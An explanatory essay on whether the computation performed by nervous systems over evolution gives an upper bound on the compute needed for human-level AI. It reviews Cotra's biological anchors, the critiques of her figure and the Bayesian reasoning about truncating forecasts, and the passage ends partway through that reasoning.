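# Upper Bounds from Evolution and the Brain in Estimates of the Compute AI Needs

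## The question and the terms needed to state it

Evolution produced human intelligence through hundreds of millions of years of selection on nervous systems. Nervous systems compute, in that they turn incoming signals into other signals, which raises the question of how much computation they did before the human brain appeared. The answer interests forecasters of artificial intelligence because it seems to set an upper bound on the computation AI needs. If a process with no foresight reached human intelligence with a certain amount of computation, then some method can reach it with that amount or less. The best-known figure, about 10^41 operations, comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviews the report at length.

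AI developers mostly train neural networks rather than breed systems by simulated evolution. They start with a large program full of adjustable numbers and use gradient descent, which changes those numbers a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the program's errors. Forecasters disagree about whether the evolutionary figure should have any influence on an estimate of the compute gradient descent would need. A commenter in an online discussion of Cotra's report illustrated the disagreement by asking whether anyone should change their estimate for neural networks if the estimate for re-running evolution had been 10^60 operations instead of 10^43.

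In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in his book *Mind Children* that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would match that speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and has long written about the dangers of AI, recalled in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that around 2006 somebody on the internet added up the computation of all brains before modern humans and got about 10^43 operations, though he was sure only that the exponent was forty-something. Cotra made her report public on LessWrong on 18 September 2020, in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Yudkowsky's essay, published in December 2021, is a fictional dialogue in which he rejects the whole practice of timing AI by comparison with biology. Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended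 Cotra's approach the same month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). The question about 10^60 operations comes from the comments under that reply.

The commenter attributed 10^43 to Cotra, but her number is a hundred times smaller, and 10^43 is closer to the number Yudkowsky remembered. The question is the same with either number.

### Counting computation

The unit throughout is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A FLOP count is a total, and rates are given in "FLOP per second". Many authors write both as "FLOPS", which makes them easy to confuse. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^60 is seventeen orders of magnitude larger than 10^43. Older authors, including Moravec, counted "operations" without saying what kind, but the difference hardly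 matters at this level of precision.

Running compute is what a finished system uses as it works, usually expressed as a rate. Training compute is the total used to produce the system. For the brain, *Biological Anchors* reports a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, from a study by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. The same essay notes that a supercomputer in Japan could already reach the top of that range, yet nobody had obtained human-level AI from it. A machine that fast is of little use for this purpose without a trained system to run on it. Excluding a much lower estimate based on a single human childhood, Cotra's lowest estimate for training a neural network to human level was about 10^30 FLOP, which would take the Japanese machine some 300,000 years.

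Moravec estimated the compute needed to run one brain. The evolutionary estimates instead add up the compute it took to produce brains over evolutionary history, so they are comparable to training compute.

### Requirements and bounds

A compute requirement is the total FLOP needed to produce a stated capability, given a method and a state of knowledge. Two requirements are comparable only if they are for the same capability. Cotra's target was "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Yudkowsky writes of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which a later report from Open Philanthropy defines as AI that could readily perform roughly all cognitive tasks. These thresholds differ, but the difference doesn't affect the argument about evolution. A requirement is infinite if the method stops improving before it reaches the capability,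 however much computation its users add.

A hard upper bound is a value that a compute requirement certainly does not exceed, and a soft upper bound is one that it probably does not exceed. Cotra combined six estimates, each based on a biological comparison, and treated the highest, the evolutionary total, as a soft upper bound. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, she gave the six a combined weight of 90% and kept the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

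Nobody knows how much compute AI needs, so a forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of amounts, for which orders of magnitude are the natural scale. The simplest such distribution is log-uniform, which gives every order of magnitude in the range the same probability. A forecaster who is sure only that 10^23 FLOP is too little and 10^60 FLOP is enough would spread the probability evenly over 37 orders of magnitude. Each would get about 2.7%, and the median would be 10^41.5 FLOP.

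Suppose this forecaster learns that the requirement cannot exceed 10^43. Truncation removes the probability above a bound and scales up the rest until it sums to one. Of the 37 orders of magnitude, the 17 above the bound drop to zero and the 20 below it rise to 5% each. The median falls to 10^33, and the chance that the requirement lies within the first four orders of magnitude above 10^23 rises from about 11% to 20%. A soft bound removes only part of the probability above it. If the forecaster keeps 10% above 10^43, each of the 20 lower orders of magnitude gets 4.5%.

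The size of these changes depends entirely on how much probability was above the bound before truncation. If someone's whole distribution was already between 10^24 and 10^36, a bound of either 10^43 or 10^60 would leave their estimate unchanged.

The worked example also leaves open a question that matters a good deal: the requirement of *which method*?

### Three costs under one name

"The compute needed for human-level AI" can mean at least three different numbers, though participants in the debate often speak of it as one. Here t is a date, and the capability is the same throughout.

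- E(t) is the cost of evolutionary search: the FLOP it would take, with the knowledge of date t, to reach the capability by re-running something like natural selection.
- N(t) is the cost of a neural-network method, in practice gradient descent on a large network.
- M(t) is the cheapest-method cost, the lowest requirement among all methods available at t.

The first two are method costs, each belonging to one way of doing the job. The third is a minimum over all of them, including methods that are neither evolutionary search nor gradient descent. By definition, then,

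M(t) ≤ E(t) and M(t) ≤ N(t).

No such inequality connects N(t) with E(t). Suppose evolutionary search would take 10^41 FLOP. If gradient descent would take 10^33, the most efficient method takes at most 10^33. If gradient descent would take 10^50, or would never succeed, the most efficient method still takes at most 10^41, because evolutionary search remains available. The evolutionary figure is therefore an upper bound on M(t) but not on N(t).

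In Go, for example, a program could in principle play perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end, though this would take far more compute than all the computers in the world could provide. That amount is a valid upper bound on the compute needed to play Go well, but it doesn't show that any particular learning method, picked in advance, would play well with that much compute or any other amount.

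The evolutionary total may not be a sound bound on M, because re-running evolution might take more computation than took place inside animals' nervous systems. Even without an inequality relating N and E, E may still be *evidence* about N, as a person's height is evidence about their weight. Independence here is the claim that learning how much compute one method needs doesn't change the probabilities for how much another method needs.

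The December 2021 exchange shows how easily people confuse the three quantities. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy suggests that the report's calculation provides "at least a soft upper bound" on the computation that human-level intelligence requires. That calculation is for neural networks, so the character is offering an estimate of N as a bound on M. Yudkowsky's own character replies that the architecture may not be able to produce human intelligence at all, which is a claim about N, and that the estimates will be "wildly inapplicable" to whatever method gets there first, which is a claim about M. The commenter under Karnofsky's reply then asked whether a change in E should change anyone's view of N.

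Karnofsky's position is easiest to read as one about M. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he writes that Cotra's report "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, which he thinks they almost certainly will not do. He values the calculation because it indicates when even a wasteful route would become affordable, and he thinks cheaper routes may turn up before then. His bounds are on calendar dates. Converting FLOP to a date also requires estimates of the price of computing and of what someone will spend on it, so a bound on the date can be no more certain than those estimates.

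### Costs depend on what people know

Each of the three compute requirements is given for a particular date because it changes as people learn more. This is Yudkowsky's central argument against Moravec. He argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people understand about cognition and algorithms, and a function that gives the computing power required at each level of understanding. Available computing power follows a regular curve that one can extend, but he writes that almost nothing is known about the function.

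Yudkowsky illustrates the point with an imaginary computer of practically unlimited power. Researchers who received one in 1960 might have found no quicker way to AGI than an evolutionary tournament among computer programs, which would take 10^43 operations. Researchers in 2021 knew about gradient descent, which he roughly estimates had reduced the operations needed by ten orders of magnitude. In the notation above, M(1960) would have been about equal to E(1960), and by 2021 M would have fallen well below it. He offers this as a concession to people who insist on biological comparisons, and he does not vouch for the numbers.

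Cotra dealt with the dependence by fixing a date. Part 3 of her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), is subtitled "Hypotheses and 2020 training computation requirements", and it defines the requirement as the computation that training would take with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. Tom Davidson's later Open Philanthropy report explains that, under this definition, experts of 2020 receive the computing power, have roughly two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run, and then succeed. The definition would be hard to apply without this period, because nobody knows how to use a computer many orders of magnitude larger than any they have worked with.

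*Biological Anchors* recounts that Cotra then assumed better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, or cut it by about a factor of ten per decade. A task that needs 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods would need 10^32 around 2030. Yudkowsky objects that the large savings come from changes of method, which a steady rate of improvement within one method does not capture. Cotra's adjustment describes a gradual decline in N, while Yudkowsky expects M to fall faster than N.

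The compute that evolutionary search needs is not fixed either. Someone who knew which episodes of natural history mattered for intelligence could leave out the rest (the essay on Astral Codex Ten suggests Australia's marsupials as a candidate for omission), and E would fall. As long as people do not forget methods, M can only stay level or fall, so an upper bound on M that holds in 2020 also holds in every later year. A central estimate, by contrast, goes out of date as soon as somebody finds a method that needs less compute.

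### The two answers

With these terms the commenter's question becomes: if the estimate of E rises from 10^43 to 10^60 FLOP, should the probabilities for N change?

Those who answer yes hold that a forecaster who is unsure of N should start by spreading probability over the orders of magnitude between an amount known to be too little and an amount believed to be enough. If the upper end moves from 10^43 to 10^60, the same probability is spread over more orders of magnitude, so each gets less, and low estimates for neural networks lose some support.

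Those who answer no think gradient descent and evolutionary search use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs doesn't help estimate how much the other needs. In their view, neural networks might reach human-level ability with far less compute than either estimate, or might level off and never reach it, and revising the estimate for evolution makes neither outcome more or less likely.

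## How the evolutionary and brain figures are obtained, and whether they are upper bounds

Cotra's evolutionary figure is the product of three numbers: how many animals were alive at a typical moment, how much each one's nervous system computed per second, and how long this went on. For the duration she took the age of the first neurons, about 600 million years, and rounded it to 10^16 seconds. For the other two numbers she used nematodes, a phylum of mostly tiny worms. Estimates of their population run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she assumed that each worm performs about 10,000 FLOP per second. The middle of the population range gives

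10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra reasoned that the roughly seven billion people alive today, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, together compute about as much as all living nematode worms. But people were far scarcer for most of the past, while tiny animals were probably about as common as they are now, so nematodes account for most of the computation over the whole period of evolution. The estimate counts whole populations, including animals that left no descendants, because natural selection works by comparing animals with one another.

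### Counting neurons instead of animals

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had already made a similar estimate by counting neurons. They started with 10^19 living insects and assigned each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, a deliberately high figure, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiplied by ten to account for all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

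The next step is to decide how much computation per second it takes to imitate one neuron. Shulman and Bostrom took their figures from a 2008 study of brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, and the figures depend on how much of the cell's behaviour the model includes. The totals below are those figures multiplied by 10^25 neurons and by a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds.

| How the neuron is modelled | FLOP per second per neuron | Total FLOP |
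|---|---|---|
| Abstract models that treat groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The paper itself gives the range as a speed, 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, which a machine would need to complete the whole billion years of computation in one year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the totals are 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The upper total agrees with the table, but the lower one is a thousand times smaller than the paper's stated inputs imply, so the table is probably more reliable.

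Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is slightly below the lowest total in the table. The best-studied nematode has about 300 neurons, so her 10,000 FLOP per second per worm is about 30 FLOP per second per neuron, which falls between the values in the first two rows. Her total is lower mainly because her estimate involves about thirty times fewer neurons.

The duration can change the result by a factor of two or three, and the number of nematodes is uncertain by two orders of magnitude. The largest uncertainty is the compute per neuron, which varies by ten orders of magnitude. Better counts of animals would not reduce it, because it depends on which parts of a neuron's activity matter for intelligence. The same problem affects estimates for the human brain. The estimates cited in Carlsmith's 2020 study run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second, a much wider spread than the range that *Biological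 Anchors* quotes from him.

The rows that require the most compute may not matter for an upper bound, though, because someone re-running evolution wouldn't have to copy real neurons faithfully. They could use any artificial unit that takes little compute, provided that selection could build intelligence out of it.

### The missing environment

All these figures are estimates of the computation in nervous systems, but an upper bound must be based on the computation people would use to repeat the process. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, observe that critics of Cotra's figure do not explicitly distinguish between these two quantities.

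Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, argues that Cotra left out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Neurons respond to stimuli, so a simulation has to compute what a worm encounters before it can compute what the worm's neurons do. He compares this to AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go, where the computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Sempere accepts that literally re-running evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans, but doubts that 10^41 FLOP would be enough to do it.

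He does not know how large the omission is. At the low end, the video game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. Simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere could take more computing power than any existing supercomputer has, and he mentions one of 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second intended solely for modelling the atmosphere. He recommends that people change their views only modestly, by about 0.1% if they give the evolutionary figure little weight and about 10% if they relied on it more.

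A commenter under the post pointed out that Cotra had considered the problem in her report. She assumed that most of the computation in training goes to running the model and little to running the environment. This is clearly true for text, images and video. She was less sure about agents that learn in simulated worlds, but she noted that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and saw no reason for the environment's share to grow. Another commenter replied that this is easier to believe about training on text than about re-running evolution.

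A third commenter tried to estimate how much computation a simulated Earth could devote to the environment. The neurons take 10^25 FLOP for each simulated second. Using another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would raise the total by 40%, which is negligible on this scale. The Earth has 5 × 10^14 square metres of surface, so this provides about 10^10 FLOP per second for each square metre, or 10^12 for each ten-metre square. That is about the speed of a high-end graphics card, which can run a detailed physical simulation of a small area.

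The same commenter noted that the answer changes if every worm needs its own detailed surroundings. The allowance is only a few thousand FLOP per second for each worm when divided among 10^21 worms. Giving each worm a modest graphics processor of 10^11 FLOP per second would bring the total to about 10^48 FLOP. The commenter doubted that the worms matter much and thought that reductions elsewhere could lower the total by perhaps six orders of magnitude.

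The size of Sempere's correction depends mostly on how the compute needed to simulate the environment scales. The correction is small if that compute grows with the territory, but could be seven orders of magnitude if it grows with the number of animals. Nobody in the discussion settled this. One participant added that simple organisms do a great deal of computing outside their neurons, for example in their immune systems, and that counting only neurons means treating all of this as part of the environment. Another reply was that the software equivalent of evolution might be very long training on fairly simple games, with no realistic planet.

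### The size of each correction

Ahuja and Schmidt collected the published criticisms and attached a number to each where they could. They wrote their report during a mentorship programme in 2023, working about ten hours a week for two months, and posted it as a draft they had not fully checked. The report is useful for comparing the criticisms, but some of its numbers should be used with caution.

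Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that simulating the environment would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, too little to change the total of 10^41. The lower figure is for a computer that can run Minecraft, running for 10^16 seconds, and the higher one is for a machine used for atmospheric modelling, running for the same time. Both assume that one computer could simulate the surroundings of all 10^21 animals. With one Minecraft computer per animal, the total would be 5 × 10^48, close to the commenter's estimate for graphics processors. They also spent about 15 hours trying to specify the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve. They gave up partly because the method's appeal was that it relied on what evolution actually took, and a figure for such a world would not.

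At the opposite extreme, a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose estimated the compute needed to simulate the molecules. The estimate assumes one FLOP per second for each atom. It multiplies ten billion people by 10^28 atoms each, then by a million to cover other life and the environment, and then by 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^60 FLOP. The question about neural networks under Karnofsky's post uses the same number, which may or may not be a coincidence. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per second is much too low because atoms affect each other, and they consider the factor of a million arbitrary. They also doubt that every atom in every person was relevant to intelligence.

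The forecaster Ege Erdil used physics to limit how much computation could have happened on Earth at all. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and this minimum rises with temperature. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, would allow 10^47 erasures. Erdil then reduced this in four steps:

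- two or three orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- four or five because physical systems work far less efficiently than the minimum;
- two or three because most of the energy did not go into evolution;
- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin.

He arrived at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. This would be a reasonable upper bound on the computation done by living things, including computation outside neurons. But it is not an upper bound on the compute needed to re-run evolution because, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process did.

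Ahuja and Schmidt then lowered the upper bound by assuming that nature turned energy into computation no more efficiently than a human body or a human brain does. The results were 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, both slightly below Cotra's figure. These bounds depend on how little of the Earth's energy went into computing. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP per second it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from a joule. If the Earth's whole energy budget had gone into computing at that efficiency for a billion years, the total would be about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. A bound of 6 × 10^40 therefore holds only if no more than about one part in three million of the energy went into computing. That may well be true, since plants capture little of the sunlight and animals eat only some of the plants, but it is an ecological estimate that the laws of physics don't guarantee. Ahuja and Schmidt also warn that converting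 energy into FLOP might be fundamentally flawed.

Two further criticisms come without a compute estimate. In her review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin argues that re-running evolution also requires a space of possible brain designs to search. Evolution's space may be much larger than the one researchers explored in 2020, in ways nobody knows how to specify. For example, brains can change their wiring during life, while most neural networks keep a fixed structure. If the space programmers chose contained no design capable of general intelligence, no amount of computation would be enough. Marius Hobbhahn makes the opposite criticism. He argues that evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that the evolution anchor deserves less weight, and he gives it only 3%.

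### Whether one run would be enough

Even if simulating the environment takes little compute and 10^41 FLOP is enough for one complete re-run of evolution, the re-run may not produce human-level intelligence. We know of one planet where evolution did so, but anyone who asks how often this happens must live on such a planet, however rare they are. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way observers come to exist determines which evidence they can see.

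If a run takes C FLOP and succeeds with probability p, a success takes C/p FLOP on average. If one run in a million succeeds, 10^41 FLOP becomes 10^47. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a case in which most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one in which only one in 10^1000 does, so that nobody could ever succeed by re-running evolution.

Whether humanity's existence counts against the second case depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of their kind. Every evolved civilisation finds that evolution succeeded on its planet, however rare success is, so the mere fact that humans evolved is then no evidence of how hard it was. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many such observers exist.

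A thought experiment in the paper shows the difference. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. A person learns that their room is one of the first ten. Under self-sampling, being in one of those rooms is a hundred times more likely after heads, so they should believe in heads with probability 100/101. Under self-indication, they should have favoured tails by a hundred to one before learning this, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two factors cancel and leave even odds.

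Applied to evolution, self-indication favours the easy case by a factor of about 10^1000, because that many times as many planets would have people like us. A factor that large would override almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom understand why readers may object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no observation. They note that the same rule makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as one gives that idea any positive prior probability. People who reject the rule for this reason have to look for evidence in the fossil record and living animals.

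The most useful evidence for dealing with selection effects is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Selection effects guarantee that whatever human intelligence required will appear among human ancestors, but not that it will appear in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago and elephants about 100 million years ago, and both are capable of impressive feats. This evidence covers much of the period in Cotra's calculation, which starts with the first neurons.

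Convergent evolution is incomplete evidence that human-level intelligence evolves easily. The brains of octopuses and crows may use methods that don't extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program's methods don't. Nervous systems may have appeared only once, and the common ancestor may have had some unusual feature that made later progress possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins inherited from a common ancestor. The step from a crow's abilities to a person's happened only once, although humans may have prevented other species from repeating it by occupying the niche first. Shulman's slides on the same subject list much the same remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, it is a hard step from animals such as chimpanzees and crows, or the common ancestor's brain design was lucky.

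A comment on LessWrong suggests a common cause for the intelligence of humans, crows and elephants. In two old charts of the fossil record, brain size relative to body size hardly rose during the age of the dinosaurs and increased only after the mass extinction that ended it. If the charts are right, all three may owe their intelligence to the same chance event, which would make crows and elephants weaker as independent evidence. The charts do not cover octopuses, whose soft bodies leave few fossils.

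The timing of evolution provides another clue. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson modelled evolution as a series of "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On planets where all the steps succeed, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time, with about as much time left after the last step as between steps. The Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, which suggests only a few hard steps. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom also infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

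This limits the number of hard steps but not how improbable each one was. Among planets where intelligence evolves, a step with a one-in-a-thousand chance and a step with a one-in-a-trillion chance take about the same time. One very improbable step after the first neurons would invalidate the bound.

Erdil nevertheless put the correction for selection effects at no more than six orders of magnitude. He relied on a model of Hanson's in which roughly one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that expands through space. The correction is much smaller than twenty orders because one long run is much better than many short ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that the chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. With six steps, a run about 2,000 times as long would roughly make up for odds of one in 10^20, because 2,000 to the sixth power is nearly 10^20. This adds about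 three orders of magnitude to the compute, and with only three steps it would add nearly seven. Some steps, such as the origin of life, came before neurons, and a programmer could skip them. Erdil also considered that everything relevant to general intelligence may have developed in the last ten million years, in which case no correction is needed. Ahuja and Schmidt stress how much these results depend on the one model.

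### How a re-run could be cheaper

The corrections so far mostly raise the compute estimate, but there are also good reasons to expect that people could produce intelligence with less compute than evolution needed. Natural selection favors intelligence only when it helps animals reproduce. Often it doesn't help enough to make up for the energy that brains use and the delay in maturity, especially in animals that are likely to die young. Much of selection also acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. A programmer could reward intelligence directly, with tests that become harder in small steps.

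Shulman and Bostrom list other forms of waste. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal and makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. It can also get stuck on a design that no small change improves, where a person would notice and try something else. A simulated animal need not live out its whole life if a short test can show how capable it is. Cotra adds that population sizes in nature depend on how much food is available, and were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also obscures the differences in ability that selection acts on, which artificial tests could measure much more cleanly.

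Nobody knows how much compute all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubt that it would be enough to make a re-run feasible soon. For an upper bound, a saving of seven orders would offset the compute used by giving every worm a graphics processor. The same artificial tests would also reduce the need for a realistic world. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence closely imitates nature, although a sceptic could reply that only natural environments have ever produced intelligence.

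However, the possible reductions and increases in compute are not equally certain. A programmer who simplified the environment might remove whatever made intelligence advantageous, and would find out only when the run failed. Such reductions would also help little if the odds of intelligence evolving on Earth were one in 10^1000.

### A single lifetime and a copied brain

The computation a human brain does while growing up is also sometimes used as a bound. Epoch AI lists it among Cotra's six hypotheses as the lifetime anchor. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second the total is about 10^24 FLOP, seventeen orders of magnitude below the evolutionary figure.

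The lifetime figure covers only learning after birth, so it does not bound the compute needed to train a system from scratch. A newborn's brain already has a structure, ways of learning and drives that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. The figure would be an upper bound for someone who could build a system with everything a newborn's brain starts with, but nobody knows how to do that, and a network that starts with random numbers has none of it. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about twenty times the lifetime figure, yet GPT-4 could not do everything an adult can. The nematodes in Cotra's estimate would perform the same amount of computation in about two seconds.

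The other figure comes from whole brain emulation, scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. With 10^11 neurons, the compute figures in the table above imply roughly 10^14 FLOP per second for a very simple model of each neuron, 10^17 for a Hodgkin-Huxley model and up to 10^21 if each neuron is divided into compartments. Carlsmith's 2020 study instead estimates how much computation would match what the brain does, without necessarily copying its parts.

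An emulation would bound running compute if researchers could scan a whole human brain and knew what level of detail was enough. Shulman and Bostrom mention that models of single neurons predict their behaviour impressively well but could still contain small errors that matter. Until both problems are solved, the method is unavailable and cannot lower M, the compute required by the least demanding method. If they were solved, M would fall enormously, because the copy would already be trained. Even at 10^21 FLOP per second, running it for a year takes only 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But scanning depends on microscopes and tissue preparation, so a FLOP count can't be used to predict when it will be possible.

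### How much probability to leave above 10^41

None of this evidence provides a hard upper bound. Even the 10^60 FLOP of the molecular simulation might not be enough if evolution on Earth was extraordinarily lucky. No calculation can settle how soft the bound at 10^41 FLOP should be, because the largest additions to the compute and the largest savings are both unknown.

A probability of about 20% that evolutionary search would need more than 10^41 FLOP seems reasonable on the evolutionary evidence alone. Exceeding that figure would require an environment that takes a lot of compute to simulate, an improbable step after the first neurons, or a failure to find the right kind of artificial brain, and the added compute would have to outweigh any reductions elsewhere. A reduction of several orders of magnitude would offset most of the moderate upward corrections. Cotra disagreed with the view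 that AI would need substantially more computation than all animal brains performed, but wrote that the evolutionary hypothesis should still give that possibility substantial weight.

The probability that the compute required by the least demanding method exceeds 10^41 should be somewhat lower, perhaps 10%, because every other available method would have to exceed 10^41 too. It shouldn't be much lower than that. If workable designs for intelligence are so rare that evolution was lucky to find one, other methods would probably have trouble finding them too. Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption could reasonably go down to 5%, and someone who thinks the step from apes to humans was a fluke could go well above 10%.

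Some of the probability that AI needs more compute than Cotra's bound of 10^41 FLOP should go to values far above it. If the environment takes a lot of compute to simulate, or the search has moderately bad luck, the requirement would be somewhere between 10^41 and about 10^48 FLOP. Extremely bad luck or an unsuitable space of designs would put it far beyond 10^60 FLOP or make it infinite. Raising the bound to 10^48 would therefore cover many of the ways Cotra's figure could be too low, but raising it further to 10^60 would add little.

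## Three ways one method's cost can inform an estimate of another's

If there is a 10% chance that every method needs more than 10^41 FLOP, how the other 90% divides among smaller amounts depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand and what they learn from the evolutionary figure. They might learn that intelligence is achievable at all (existence), that at least one method needs no more than some amount of compute (truncation), or that difficulties in one method tend to go with difficulties in another (correlation). These effects differ in size and sometimes work in opposite directions, so it helps to calculate them separately.

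Truncation is a special case of conditioning, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. A forecaster starts with a prior, which is their probabilities before seeing the evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, conditioning raises the probability of every possibility the evidence doesn't exclude by the same factor, so one that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. The rule also requires the forecaster to condition on everything they have just learned, not just part of it.

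### An illustrative forecaster

A hypothetical forecaster is unsure about both N, the compute neural networks would require, and E, the compute evolutionary search would require. The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. For each method, the forecaster spreads probability over the exponent (the 35 in 10^35) in a normal distribution, or bell curve, which puts about two-thirds of the probability within one standard deviation of the mean.

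- For neural networks the mean is 35 and the standard deviation 6, so N probably lies between 10^29 and 10^41 FLOP.
- For evolutionary search the mean is 45 and the standard deviation 8, so E probably lies between 10^37 and 10^53 FLOP.

The forecaster treats N and E as independent and considers no other methods, so M, the compute needed by the least demanding method, is the lower of the two. A real forecaster would allow for methods nobody has thought of yet, which would make low values of M more likely.

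The probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough is 20.2% for neural networks and 3.0% for evolutionary search. The probability that both need more is 0.798 × 0.970, or about 77.3%, so the probability that at least one works with 10^30 FLOP is about 22.7%.

### Existence

The distributions above assume that both methods work with some finite amount of compute. Suppose instead that the forecaster initially gives a 10% chance that no method works with any amount of compute, and applies the distributions to the remaining 90%. Their chance of success at 10^30 FLOP is then 20.4%. If they learn that some method has succeeded, the 10% drops to zero, the other probabilities grow by a factor of 1/0.9, and the chance of success at 10^30 FLOP returns to 22.7%.

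The amount of compute the successful method used doesn't affect this calculation. A success at 10^60 FLOP removes the same 10% as a success at 10^41. Epoch AI describes Cotra as treating the brain as a "proof of concept", and a proof of concept is equally good at either amount. The existence of a successful method is therefore no reason to change an estimate for neural networks when the evolutionary figure moves from 10^43 to 10^60.

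It is also weak evidence on its own, because it rules out an infinite requirement but not an absurdly large one, such as the compute needed to repeat evolution if only one planet in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence.

One method's success removes only the doubts about another method that the two share. Suppose the forecaster sees a 10% chance that no computation can produce intelligence and, if some computation can, a 20% chance that gradient descent levels off before it gets there. Evolution's success removes the first doubt, at least for people who accept that a computer could reproduce what matters in a brain, but not the second. The chance that neural networks ever succeed rises from 72% to 80%, and the chance that they succeed with 10^30 FLOP rises from 14.6% to 16.2%.

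One complication is that forecasters have always known about human intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as the problem of old evidence. In 1915 Einstein became more confident of general relativity after working out that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He had made no new observation, so there seemed to be nothing to condition on. A common reply is that he learned the logical fact that the theory implied the old data.

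Adding up the computation of all nervous systems is similar, since it mostly combines facts that biologists already had. A forecaster can still learn from the total, because few people know it before calculating it. By contrast, almost anyone who thinks neural networks might reach human-level intelligence already knows that human brains do, and probably allowed for this when choosing a prior, so reducing their doubt again for the same reason would be double counting.

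### Truncation

Now suppose the forecaster learns only that the cheapest method costs at most 10^u FLOP, without learning which method that is. Let F(u) be the prior probability that M is at most 10^u. For any smaller exponent x, conditioning gives

new probability that M is at most 10^x = F(x) / F(u).

Every probability below the bound grows by the same factor, 1/F(u). The factor is 1.01 if 99% of the prior was already below the bound, 1.11 if 90% was, and 2 if only half was. For the earlier forecaster with an even spread from 10^23 to 10^60, the factor for a bound at 10^43 was 1.85.

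The illustrative forecaster is closer to the 90% case. M exceeds 10^41 FLOP only if both methods need more than that. The probability of this is 15.9% for neural networks, 69.1% for evolutionary search, and 11.0% for both together. The other 89.0% lies below the bound, so the factor is 1.12, and the chance that some method works with 10^30 FLOP rises from 22.7% to 25.4%. A bound of 10^60 would make no visible difference, because the chance that both methods need more than that was already less than one in a million.

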